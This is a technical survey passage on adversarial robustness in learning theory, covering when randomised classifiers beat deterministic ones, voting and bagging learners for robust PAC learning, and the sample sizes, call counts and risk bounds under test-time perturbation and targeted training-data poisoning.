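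In part of their argument, Awasthi and colleagues change some of a classifier's labels without raising its risk. They consider a point z with label 1 such that every ball of radius r containing z also contains a point labelled 0, and they change the label of z to 0. Any input that the adversary can move to z is the centre of such a ball. If the input's correct label is 1, the adversary could already make the classifier err on it, so the change does no harm. If the correct label is 0, the adversary can no longer cause an error by moving the input to z. They show that some optimal classifier has no such points, for either label. Under that classifier, every point lies in a ball of radius r that has a single label throughout, although the ball need not be centred on the point.

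In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) model classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary replaces the distribution of inputs for each label with another one, without moving any probability mass further than r. Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space this game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so an optimal classifier does not need to randomise.

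The adversary's "pure" strategy may still be random in practice, because it can split the probability at one input between several destinations. The regularised game of Pinot and colleagues, which has no pure equilibrium, does not allow this.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, one of two papers from 2024 that describe the optimal classifiers, gives a counterpart to the simple rule for η. It uses a function η̂ that plays the role of the probability of label 1 after an optimal attack. Returning 1 where η̂ > 1/2 and returning 1 where η̂ ≥ 1/2 are both optimal. The first rule gives in effect the smallest optimal region for label 1, and the second gives the largest.

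According to *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the union and the intersection of two optimal regions are also optimal. The threshold theorem gives a short proof. An equal mixture of two optimal classifiers has a robust risk no greater than the average of theirs, which is the optimum. The mixture's risk also equals the average robust risk of the "either" and "both" rules, which correspond to the union and the intersection. Neither rule's risk can be below the optimum, so both must equal it.

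### Three classes whose perturbation balls meet in pairs

Nicolás García Trillos, Matt Jacobs and Jakwang Kim studied the multiclass problem in two papers from 2023. They showed that optimal measurable solutions still exist with more than two labels, but one of their examples shows that an optimal classifier may have to be random.

In a simple version of this example, three equally likely points each have a different label. Any two of their perturbation balls overlap, but no point lies in all three.

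A deterministic classifier gives each point in the overlap of two balls only one label, so it is robust on at most one of the three points and its robust risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that always returns the same label achieves 2/3.

A random classifier can return each of the two labels with probability 1/2 where two balls overlap, and return a ball's own label elsewhere in that ball. No perturbation then causes an error with probability above 1/2, so the adversary-first risk is 1/2.

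No random classifier does better. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the lowest probabilities of the correct label in the three balls. At a point where the first two balls meet, the probabilities of labels 1 and 2 add up to at most 1, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. The same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives 2(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) ≤ 3, so the average of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is at most 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that this optimal classifier is a mixture of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and returns the highest-ranked label whose ball contains the input. All six are correct on every unaltered point, and each has a robust risk of 2/3.

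With two labels, changing the cut-off assigns disputed points to one label, so the examples with that label benefit together. With three labels, there are disputes between labels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. No matter how a deterministic rule settles these disputes, at most one label is favoured in both of its disputes.

The advantage of randomness depends on the adversary's radius r. Suppose the three points are at distance 2 from one another. If r is below 1, the balls do not meet and both optimal risks are 0. From r = 1 up to about 1.155, the balls meet only in pairs, and randomness lowers the optimal risk from 2/3 to 1/2. At larger radii, all three balls share a point where the probabilities of the three labels add up to at most 1, so the best random classifier also has a risk of 2/3.

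### The conflict graph

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Sihui Dai and colleagues to extend this analysis to any distribution on finitely many points. It uses a conflict graph with one vertex for each data point and an edge between two points if they have different labels and their perturbation balls intersect.

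A deterministic classifier can be robust on a set of points exactly when no two of them are joined. The best robust accuracy a deterministic classifier can achieve is therefore the largest total probability of such a set. Finding this set is a version of the set packing problem, which is hard to solve in general.

For a random classifier, let qᵢ be the lowest probability of the correct label in the ball around point i. If several points with different labels have balls that share a location, their qᵢ add up to at most 1, because the label probabilities at that location add up to 1. Conversely, a classifier can achieve any numbers qᵢ between 0 and 1 that satisfy these constraints. At each location z, it gives every label a probability equal to the largest qᵢ among the points with that label whose balls contain z, and gives any remaining probability to an arbitrary label. The best accuracy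 is therefore the largest average of the qᵢ, weighted by the probabilities of the points, and linear programming finds it efficiently.

When there are only two labels, every edge joins a label-0 point to a label-1 point, so the graph is bipartite. The threshold argument shows that randomness then has no advantage. Take the best random classifier's numbers qᵢ and draw α uniformly between 0 and 1. Keep each label-1 point with qᵢ > α and each label-0 point with qᵢ ≥ 1 − α. If two joined points both survived, their values would sum to more than 1, which the constraints forbid. A deterministic classifier can therefore be robust on all the surviving points. Each point survives with probability qᵢ, so the average accuracy over α equals the random classifier's accuracy, and some α gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as accurate.

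With more labels, the 2025 paper identifies two patterns that can create an advantage for randomness:

- several points with different labels have balls that meet in pairs but share no common location, as in the three-point example;
- the conflict graph contains a ring of five, seven or a larger odd number of points in which only neighbours conflict, or the reverse pattern, in which all pairs conflict except neighbours.

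Some choice of probabilities for the points produces a gap if and only if at least one of the two is present.

A ring of five equally likely points is an example of the second pattern. A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two of the points, which cannot be neighbours, so its best robust risk is 3/5. A random classifier can set every qᵢ to 1/2, for a robust risk of 1/2. The paper gives each point its own label, but three labels are enough because only neighbours need different ones.

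The choice of norm also matters. If the adversary can change each coordinate by at most r, the perturbation balls are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If every two boxes in a group intersect, all of them share a point, because intervals have this property in each coordinate. The three-point example is therefore impossible under the pixel-wise limit that many image attacks use. Rings of five can still occur, so Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not rule out an advantage for randomness under this limit.

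The gap between the two risks can come close to 1/2. Suppose there are K equally likely points, each with its own label and all at the same distance from one another, and let r be half that distance. The balls of radius r around any two points touch, but no three balls share a point. A deterministic classifier can be robust on only one point, while a random one can give every point a worst-case accuracy of 1/2. With ten labels, the optimal risk is 0.9 for a deterministic classifier and 0.5 for a random one. The 2025 paper constructs distributions in which many points share each label and the gap is still close to 1/2.

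No finite example reaches a gap of 1/2. Keeping only the constraints on pairs can only help the random classifier, and a standard result on graphs then guarantees an optimal solution that assigns each point a value of 0, 1/2 or 1. A deterministic classifier can be robust on every point with value 1 and on at least one point with value 1/2, so the gap in total accuracy is less than 1/2.

The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how often such patterns occur in practice. Checking for the two patterns takes polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method for the second problem is unlikely to exist.

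### A majority vote over fixed seeds

For any number of labels, if a random classifier has adversary-first risk R, some deterministic classifier has robust risk at most 2R. As with smoothing, the deterministic classifier returns the label to which the random one gives probability above 1/2, if there is one. The factor of two cannot be reduced in general, because in the example with K labels the deterministic risk is 1 − 1/K and the random risk is 1/2, so their ratio approaches 2 as K grows.

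A designer can rarely compute these probabilities exactly, so Ahmadi and colleagues propose drawing t random seeds before deployment and reusing them for every prediction. The classifier runs once with each seed and returns the majority label. The adversary may know all the seeds, so the robust risk applies.

Call an example hard if some permitted perturbation makes the random classifier err with probability at least 1/2 − η, where η is a margin between 0 and 1/2. Let |A| be the number of permitted alterations of an input. If

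t = (100/η²) · log(|A|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of seeds,

robust risk of the fixed vote ≤ share of hard examples + δ.

The share of hard examples is at most 2R/(1 − 2η). For R = 0.05, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the robust risk is at most 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135. If the errors are spread so evenly that no example is hard, the bound falls to 0.01, well below the random classifier's risk of 0.05.

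On a given altered version of an example that is not hard, each seed produces an error with probability below 1/2 − η, so by Hoeffding's inequality the majority vote of t seeds errs with probability at most e^(−2η²t). The probability that any of the |A| possible alterations fools the vote is therefore at most |A|e^(−2η²t). This bound is tiny when t is large enough, so with a typical set of seeds the vote is correct on every alteration of nearly all the examples that are not hard.

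The guarantee is very expensive for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an adversary who can change each by up to 8 whole levels has up to 17^3,072 alterations. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

t = 10,000 · (3,072 · ln 17 + ln 100) ≈ 87 million.

Every prediction would then require 87 million runs of the network.

The constant 100 accounts for much of the number of seeds required, and it is larger than the proof needs. If |A|·e^(−2η²t) is at most δ², the expected share of examples that are not hard but on which the vote fails is at most δ². By Markov's inequality, that share then exceeds δ with probability at most δ. The condition holds at t = ln(|A|/δ²)/(2η²), or about 436,000 seeds, which is still impractical. The number of seeds grows with the logarithm of |A|, so limiting the adversary reduces it. If rounding left at most 1,024 distinct images for each input,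 about 800 seeds would be enough.

The bound is consistent with the three-point example, where no deterministic classifier has a robust risk below 2/3. Under attack, the best random classifier in that example errs with probability 1/2 on every point, so all the points are hard and the bound gives no guarantee.

Ahmadi and colleagues apply the same idea to certificates. If a random procedure estimates the radius within which a classifier's label stays constant, the defender can run it with several fixed seeds and report the median estimate. The median is accurate wherever a single estimate is accurate with probability well above 1/2.

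In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi removed the randomness from randomised smoothing in some cases. Smoothing becomes deterministic if the noise has few enough possible values for the defender to run the base classifier on all of them. The defender can then compute the label probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

### An experiment with fixed filters

Ahmadi and colleagues tested fixed randomness on a defence that Minjing Dong and Chang Xu published in 2023. The filters in a neural network are small grids of weights that the network slides over an image. The defence replaces some of these filters with random ones that training does not adjust. In the original version, the network draws new random filters for every training example and every prediction.

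In the fixed version, each network draws its random filters once, before training, and keeps them. The prediction is the majority vote of 11 such networks. The original version is a single network that votes over 30 predictions with fresh filters. Both versions use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 75 per cent of the filters in the first layer are random. The attacks can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives the percentage of images that each version classified correctly.

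| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | One network, 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.03 | 85.80 |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 66.00 | 64.52 |
| PGD, 20 gradient steps | 63.02 | 62.49 |
| AutoAttack | 66.96 | 65.91 |

The fixed version did slightly better on every test. The difference under PGD is about half a percentage point, which is roughly the sampling error of each figure on 10,000 test images.

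The theorem does not cover this experiment because it concerns repeated draws from one random classifier, whereas each network here trained with its own filters and adapted to them. The experiment also compares a vote of 11 separately trained networks with a single network, and such votes often improve accuracy whether or not the filters are random. The results show that a deterministic vote can match this defence on these tests, but they do not isolate the effect of fixing the randomness. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether a version of the theorem could cover networks that train on their fixed seeds.

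The AutoAttack figures are a further reason for caution. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including improved forms of PGD, and an image normally counts as correct only if it withstands all of them. Accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore usually be lower than under ordinary PGD. Here it is about four percentage points higher for the fixed version and three for the fresh one, and both figures are also higher than those under a single gradient step. Most likely, AutoAttack did not work properly against these voting classifiers. If so, a better attack could lower all the robust accuracies in the table.

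## What randomness changes in sample size, proper learning and computation

RERM fails on some classes of VC dimension 1, but the hypotheses it returns from different samples need not err at the same points. Suppose there are 100 equally likely training samples, and the hypothesis RERM returns from each one has an error within perturbation range of 30 per cent of inputs. Suppose also that no two hypotheses err at the same point. An attacker who sees the hypothesis can fool it on 30 per cent of inputs, but one who must choose a perturbation before the sample is drawn fools at most one of the 100 hypotheses. A majority vote of all 100 makes no mistakes, because at most one of them errs at any point.

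In an August 2026 preprint, Montasser proves that a weaker form of this pattern holds in the realisable setting for every perturbation map and every class of finite VC dimension d. Let f_S be the hypothesis that RERM returns from a sample S of n independent examples. The quantity

E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of Pr over S of [f_S(z) ≠ y] ]

is at most of order (d/n)·log(n/d), so it vanishes as n grows. But for some classes,

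E over (x, y) and S of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1[f_S(z) ≠ y] ]

stays above a fixed constant for every n. The two expressions are the adversary-first and draw-first risks, with the random draw now taking place in training. They differ only in the order of the supremum and the average over samples.

### Why exchanging the supremum and the average matters

Suppose that before the learner draws its sample, the adversary commits to a rule φ that picks one permitted perturbation φ(x) for each input x. Robust learning against this rule is ordinary PAC learning. The learner in effect evaluates its hypotheses at φ(x) instead of x, which cannot raise the VC dimension above d. RERM's output is correct on every perturbation of every training input, including φ(x), so it fits the altered training data perfectly. Classical bounds then limit its average error at φ(x) to order (d/n)·log(n/d).

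This holds for every rule φ, including the most damaging one, which maps each x to the perturbation misclassified by the largest share of the hypotheses RERM might return. That rule depends on the data distribution and n, but not on the sample the learner receives. The average error against it is the adversary-first risk.

An adversary who sees the sample can use a different rule for each sample. The learner must then withstand all the rules at once, so the relevant VC dimension is that of the robust loss class, which can be infinite.

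A majority vote turns the bound on adversary-first risk into a bound on robust risk that is larger by the usual factor of two. Let a(x, y) be the largest share of the possible RERM hypotheses that err on the same perturbation of x. The vote errs somewhere in U(x) only if a(x, y) is at least 1/2, and by Markov's inequality the proportion of such examples is at most twice the average of a.

The logarithm also disappears. Montasser uses a recent result from ordinary PAC theory that the average of a² is at most c·d/n for some constant c. Since the vote errs only where a² is at least 1/4, its robust risk is at most 4c·d/n.

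### Bootstrap bagging

The vote described so far needs many independent samples, but a learner usually has only one. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, creates substitutes by resampling the training data with replacement. Montasser's learner works as follows:

1. Pick a length t uniformly at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and run RERM on them.
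3. Repeat both steps N times, with N of order d* + log(1/δ), and return the majority vote of the N hypotheses.

To see why resampling works, suppose we draw n − 1 examples with replacement from a set of n. Any given example is missing from the draw with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e. If the example is in the draw, RERM is correct on all its perturbations. Every error on those perturbations therefore comes from a draw that missed the example, and the error rate among such draws is at most e times the overall rate. The bound on adversary-first risk, applied to the uniform distribution over the n examples, limits the overall rate. An example missing from the draw serves as a new test example, so the vote also does well on new data.

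This argument bounds only the expected robust risk. The random length t gives a high-probability guarantee, because the example after each initial segment of the data was not used to build that segment's vote and can therefore test it.

The dual VC dimension d* determines how many voters the learner needs. In the ideal vote over all resamples, more than three quarters of the hypotheses are right at every perturbation, except on a small fraction of test examples. With N of order d*, the share of correct votes changes by at most 1/8 at every point of the input space simultaneously, so the majority stays correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final robust risk is at most of order

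(d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The 2019 learner of Montasser and colleagues also uses d* to limit the number of voters, but its sample size depends on that number, because the compression argument depends on how many examples are used to build all the voters. The leave-one-out argument does not, so with it d* affects only the computation.

### Binomial bagging and its proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same realisable rate in a September 2026 preprint by resampling differently. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on the examples it keeps. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^n subsets and returns the majority vote. They call the method binomial bagging because the size of a random subset has a binomial distribution.

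The proof starts with any n examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust error. For each example i, build the vote from the other n − 1 examples, and call example i hard if this vote errs on at least one perturbation of xᵢ. For each hard example, choose one perturbation zᵢ that the vote gets wrong. The claim is that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60d.

The proof begins by counting errors. For each hard example i, half of all 2^n subsets omit i, and at least half of those produce a hypothesis that errs at zᵢ, because the majority vote of their hypotheses errs there. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce an error at zᵢ. Summing over the hard examples shows that the hypotheses err, on average over all subsets, at q/4 or more of the chosen points.

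It follows that at least 1/16 of the subsets produce hypotheses that err at q/5 or more of the points. To see this, let g be the share of such subsets. They err at no more than q points each, and the others err at fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

Next, the proof counts patterns of errors. Sauer's lemma states that a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q ≥ d. The hypotheses in H therefore produce at most this many patterns of right and wrong answers on the chosen points. At least 2^n/16 subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so some single pattern must come from at least

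2^n / (16·(eq/d)^d)

subsets.

But few subsets can share such a pattern. If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is correct at zᵢ, because RERM is correct on every perturbation of the examples it trains on. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

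When d is at least 1, the inequality fails at q = 60d, where the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q is less than 60d. If d = 0, all hypotheses are the same and q is 0.

The proof uses the perturbation map only through one point zᵢ for each hard example, so it holds whether U(x) contains two points or infinitely many. When RERM runs once on each set of n − 1 examples, each hard example may involve a different hypothesis, so there is no common pattern to count. With a vote, however, the learner can err at zᵢ only if the hypotheses from at least a quarter of all subsets err there, so many of these hypotheses must share the same errors.

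Each of n random examples is equally likely to be the one left out, so a vote trained on n − 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/n. For d = 10, this bound is 1 per cent when n = 60,000. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on each initial segment of the data containing between roughly n/4 and n − 1 examples, then take the majority of those votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, this majority has a robust risk of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

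In the sampled version, on the order of d* + log(n/δ) subsets per initial segment are enough to preserve the rate. Montasser's version needs fewer RERM calls in total because it picks a random segment for each call instead of sampling repeatedly from every segment. Both methods can run these calls in parallel, whereas the boosting in the 2019 learner must run sequentially.

### The agnostic rate and the learned threshold

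When no hypothesis has zero robust risk, RERM may err on its own training examples, so the counting argument fails. A majority vote also discards information about how close the vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score, the share of subsets whose hypotheses return label 1, and choose the cut-off from data.

Let pᵢ be the highest probability, over the permitted perturbations of xᵢ, that RERM errs after training on a random subset of the other examples. Let r be the lowest number of robust errors that any hypothesis in H makes on all n examples. They prove that

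p₁ + … + p_n ≤ r + C·√(dn)

for some constant C. The term r arises because RERM makes no more robust errors on its subset than the best hypothesis for the whole sample does. The other term bounds how much worse RERM does on omitted examples than on the ones it keeps. Fair coin tosses decide which examples it keeps, and a class of VC dimension d can match n coin tosses only to within order √(dn).

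The learner divides its data into three roughly equal parts. It averages scores computed from initial segments containing between one third and two thirds of the data, then chooses the cut-off with the fewest robust errors on the last third. For each example in that third, it needs only one score, the highest in U(x) if the label is 0 or the lowest if the label is 1, so choosing the cut-off is like learning a threshold on a line. The threshold theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues guarantees that a good cut-off exists, and this step finds one from data.

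If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, the learner's robust risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R* + C·[ √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ].

The excess over R* is smaller when R* is low. With C = 1 and (d + log(1/δ))/n = 0.0015, the excess is about 1.4 percentage points for R* = 0.10 and 0.15 points for R* = 0. In the worst case over R*, the learner needs a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

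Montasser uses the 2019 reduction to the realisable case to get a slightly weaker agnostic result. The excess risk is of order √((d·log²(n) + log(1/δ))/n), and the learner needs about d*·(log n + log(1/δ)) RERM calls.

### How the rates compare

In the realisable case, the sample size of the 2019 learner grows like d·d*/ε up to logarithms, while the sample size of both 2026 learners grows like d/ε. For a class with d = 10 and the largest possible d*, 2,047, the 2019 compression bound guarantees a robust risk of 1 per cent only after about 36 million examples, even with its unspecified constants set to 1. The explicit 60d/n bound reaches an expected risk of 1 per cent at 60,000 examples.

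The new rates match those of ordinary PAC learning up to constant factors. No learner can improve on them for every perturbation map, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that, in the distribution-free setting, robustness does not increase the required sample size by more than a constant factor.

That conclusion is correct but easy to overstate. The benchmark is the lowest robust risk in H, which may be far above the lowest ordinary error. Robust learning can also need more examples than ordinary learning on particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues on two Gaussians in p dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least order √p/log p. PAC rates must hold for the hardest distribution, where learning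 halfspaces in p dimensions already takes order p examples without an adversary.

Both results come from recent preprints that disclose the use of AI systems to help develop the ideas or proofs. The realisable rate is better supported because it has two different proofs, one of them elementary. The sharp agnostic rate depends on a single preprint, which uses a threshold lemma from another preprint of August 2026.

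### A random member of the class for every query

The bagged classifiers are improper. A learner can instead randomise at prediction time so that every prediction comes from a member of H. Neither preprint states this result, but it follows from their intermediate bounds.

Suppose a classifier stores its training data and, for each query, draws a fresh bootstrap sample, runs RERM on it and returns the resulting hypothesis's label. Montasser's leave-one-out argument first bounds the average error of such draws, then applies Markov's inequality to the vote. The first step alone gives an expected adversary-first risk of order (d/n)·log(n/d) in the realisable setting, where the expectation is over the training sample. The logarithm remains because the sharper bound on a² controls how often a is large, which is enough for a vote, but does not control the average of a.

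Random subsets work as well as bootstrap samples. A version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's counting argument gives a bound of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. In the agnostic setting, dividing their inequality for the sum of the pᵢ by n bounds the expected adversary-first risk by R* plus a term of order √(d/n).

This is consistent with the 2019 theorem that no proper learner succeeds on some classes of VC dimension 1. That theorem concerns the robust risk of a single hypothesis from H. It applies to every hypothesis the random classifier draws, so for every n there is a distribution on which the average robust risk of the draws is at least 0.25. With enough data, the adversary-first risk may be 0.01 while the draw-first risk is still at least 0.25.

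Fresh randomness therefore makes proper learning possible where no deterministic proper learner exists, but only if the adversary does not see the draw. The classifier is proper only in the sense that each answer comes from a member of H, since the mixture itself is not in H. The vote is the better choice for a designer who is free to leave H, because it has a slightly better rate and involves no random draw that must be hidden from the adversary.

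### When a deterministic proper learner is enough

Some classes can be learned with a deterministic predictor from H. If no input has more than k permitted perturbations, one call to RERM is enough, and the sample size in the realisable case is of order d·log(k)/ε, up to other logarithmic factors. Montasser attributes this bound to a later version of the work by Attias and colleagues. For the medical scans with up to 9^784 alterations, the natural logarithm of k is about 1,700, so the bound grows by a large but finite factor. Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of order log(k), which bagging removes.

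Hanneke and Shaeiri identify another favourable case, which depends on the projection number of H. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. If the projection number is finite, the learner can run binomial bagging and replace the vote with that member. The result is a deterministic proper classifier with a realisable sample size of order

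(k·d·log(k) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The class from the 2019 theorem has an infinite projection number, so a single member cannot always replace a majority vote. With six inputs, the construction gives fifteen hypotheses, each weak near a different pair of inputs. At each weak point, one hypothesis disagrees with the other fourteen, and every member of the class disagrees with the majority at some weak point. No member matches the vote at all of these points, so the projection number is at least 15. Larger versions of the construction raise this bound without limit.

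### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

Bagging needs about d* calls to RERM, and d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. In ordinary PAC learning, a majority vote of three empirical risk minimisers achieves the optimal realisable rate. Montasser proves that a similarly small number of calls is not enough for robust learning when the learner can access H only through RERM.

The smallest case has d = 1 and d* = 3, so a learner with two calls should fail. Suppose the calls return f₁ and f₂, and the hypothesis with zero robust risk is some other member of a large class. The class contains two points, u and v, with these labels:

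| Hypothesis | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| every other hypothesis | 1 | 0 |

The correct labels of u and v are 1 and 0, but neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes the two points. The construction shuffles the names of the points at random, so the learner cannot tell which of the two is u. The adversary can move a test input with label 1 to u and one with label 0 to v. Whatever labels the learner's classifier gives the two points, it errs in exactly two of the four equally likely combinations of test label and shuffle, so its robust risk on such inputs averages 1/2.

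A third call returns some f₃ that labels u and v correctly, so the majority vote of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is right at both points. In this class, at most one hypothesis errs at any point the adversary can use, so the majority vote of any three is correct at every such point.

For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 hypotheses can err at the same point. If the learner has at most d* − 1 = 2^(d+1) − 2 hypotheses, they can be split into two groups of at most 2^d − 1. Then only the hypotheses in the first group all err at some point with correct label 1, and only those in the second all err at some point with correct label 0. Each returned hypothesis therefore gives both points the same label, as f₁ and f₂ do. For d = 10, a learner may therefore need 2,047 calls.

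The theorem is that for every d, every sample size n and every learner that makes fewer than d* calls, there is a class and a realisable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. More examples do not help, because the class is built so large that many wrong hypotheses still fit the whole sample, and RERM almost never returns the right one. Most test inputs also come from parts of the input space that the sample does not cover.

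The class may depend on n, so the theorem does not give a single class that is hard at every sample size. It also does not apply to a learner that knows H and can search it directly. But it does show that, in this model, robustness increases the number of RERM calls needed, not the number of examples.

### Does one call per query escape the lower bound?

The random classifier that runs RERM afresh for each query appears to need only one call, whereas the theorem requires d*. Montasser does not discuss this case, but the two results are compatible. In the theorem, all the calls are counted and the classifier is then fixed, whereas this classifier keeps calling RERM after training. The proof also does not apply to this classifier, because the points u and v depend on which hypotheses RERM returned, and an adversary who has to act before the call cannot choose them.

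The theorem's lower bound also applies to learners that store a small pool of hypotheses and draw one at random for each query. Suppose the pool is built with fewer than d* calls and has an adversary-first risk of at most 1/10. The majority vote of the pool would then have a robust risk of at most 1/5, without further calls. But the theorem implies that, on the hard classes, the vote's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. A general method therefore needs at least d* calls to build the pool, whether it takes a majority vote or draws a hypothesis at random.

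The random classifier also needs a new call for every query. Ignoring constants, with d* = 2,047 it has made more calls in total than the vote after a few thousand queries. If each call means adversarially training a neural network, even one call per query is impractical. The random classifier is more useful as proof that the lower bound depends on a fixed output than as a method.

### The guarantees side by side

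The table gives sample sizes for the realisable setting unless otherwise noted. These omit constants, logarithms other than log(k), and terms that depend on δ.

| Learner | Loss or risk | Proper? | Clean examples | RERM calls | What the adversary may know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RERM, any perturbation map | robust risk | yes | no bound in terms of d alone | 1 | the classifier |
| One RERM, at most k perturbations | robust risk | yes | d·log(k)/ε | 1 | the classifier |
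| Boosted vote, Montasser and colleagues | robust risk | no | d·d*/ε | order n^d | the classifier |
| Bootstrap bagging, Montasser | robust risk | no | d/ε; agnostic d/ε² | order d* + log(1/δ) | the classifier and all resamples |
| Binomial bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri | robust risk | no | d/ε; agnostic d/ε² | up to 2^n; about d* per segment if sampled | the classifier and all subsets |
| Fresh RERM for each query (inferred) | adversary-first risk | each draw is | d/ε; agnostic d/ε² | 1 per query | the training data, but not the draw |
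| RERM under random perturbations, Raman and colleagues | loss at level ρ | yes | agnostic d/(ρ²ε²) | 1 | irrelevant, as chance picks the perturbation |
| Learning with k noise distributions, Ahmadi and colleagues | distributional loss | yes | agnostic d/ε² | none; minimises its own loss | the classifier, but not the noise |

The rows do not rank the learners, because a low risk in one row may permit a high risk in another.

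### What remains unsettled

The rate d/ε is optimal when a learner must handle every perturbation map, but a particular map may make the problem much easier, even when d is infinite. A sharper theory therefore needs a dimension that depends on both H and U.

Montasser and colleagues proposed the robust shattering dimension in 2019. It is the largest m for which there are points x₁, …, x_m, and inputs zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ that the adversary can each perturb into xᵢ, such that for every choice of signs y₁, …, y_m some hypothesis gives the label yᵢ to all perturbations of the input zᵢ with sign yᵢ, for every i. Every learner needs at least on the order of this dimension divided by ε examples, but Montasser and colleagues left open whether that many are enough.

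Montasser's bound implies that the graph dimension from the 2022 paper is at most of order d, which settles one of that paper's conjectures. Hanneke and Shaeiri list another as open, namely that a new combinatorial dimension gives the optimal rate for each pair of H and U.

In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner has the best rate but, as stated, uses exact scores. With only 60 training examples, computing them requires running RERM on about 550 billion subsets. Montasser's agnostic learner needs far fewer RERM calls, but its rate has extra logarithms. Sampling subsets may reduce the number of calls while keeping the best rate, but Hanneke and Shaeiri analyse sampling only in the realisable case.

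It is also unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks, where adversarial training only approximates RERM. Both proofs rely on RERM making no errors on its training examples in the realisable case, and neither preprint reports experiments. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

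## When the training data are perturbed: a setting where the learner must randomise

All the learners so far train on clean examples and meet the adversary only at test time. An adversary may instead tamper with the training data. A loan applicant who can alter some of a bank's past records, for example, has no need to make the bank's classifier worse in general, as long as it approves one particular loan. The name for such an attack is instance-targeted poisoning, and Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, gave it a PAC definition. An attack with budget η runs as follows:

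1. The adversary chooses a data distribution D.
2. Chance draws a training sample S of n examples and one test example (x, y), all independently from D.
3. The adversary sees S and (x, y) and replaces up to ηn training examples with any others, which gives a poisoned sample S′.
4. The learner trains on S′ without knowing which examples are false or which input is the target.
5. The learner fails if its classifier gives x a label other than y.

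Let A_r(S′) be the classifier that the learner returns when its random bits are r. Its risk under poisoning is

E over S and (x, y) of [ sup over S′ of Pr over r of [A_r(S′)(x) ≠ y] ],

where S′ ranges over all samples that differ from S in at most ηn examples.

The formula resembles the adversary-first risk, with the training sample in place of the test input. The test input x is unaltered, so the formula does not involve the perturbation map U. The adversary can also falsify labels and prepare a different poisoned sample for each test example. Collecting more data does not dilute the attack, because the number of false examples grows in proportion to the sample size.

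### Realisable data: partition and vote

If some hypothesis in H has zero error on D, the learner does not need to randomise. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that the lowest achievable risk is then of order dη, and achieves it with a deterministic learner. This learner splits the sample into about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each, trains a classifier on each block, and returns the majority vote.

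With 100,000 examples and η = 0.001, there are 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can replace 100 examples, which changes at most 100 of the 700 votes. It can therefore change the outcome only if many of the other classifiers are already wrong about x.

The proof allows poisoning to spoil up to a sixth of the votes. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, an ordinary PAC learner, produces a classifier from each block, with expected error at most 7ηd if the block is clean. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of the classifiers would err on x without poisoning is at most 6 × 7ηd = 42ηd. If fewer than a sixth would err, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after poisoning, so the majority is right. For d = 1 and η = 0.001, the probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most 4.2 per cent, however large n is.

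The vote also provides a certificate that the prediction is stable, though not that it is correct. Each false example affects one block, so if 600 classifiers vote for a label and 100 against it, the adversary cannot change the result with 249 replacements.

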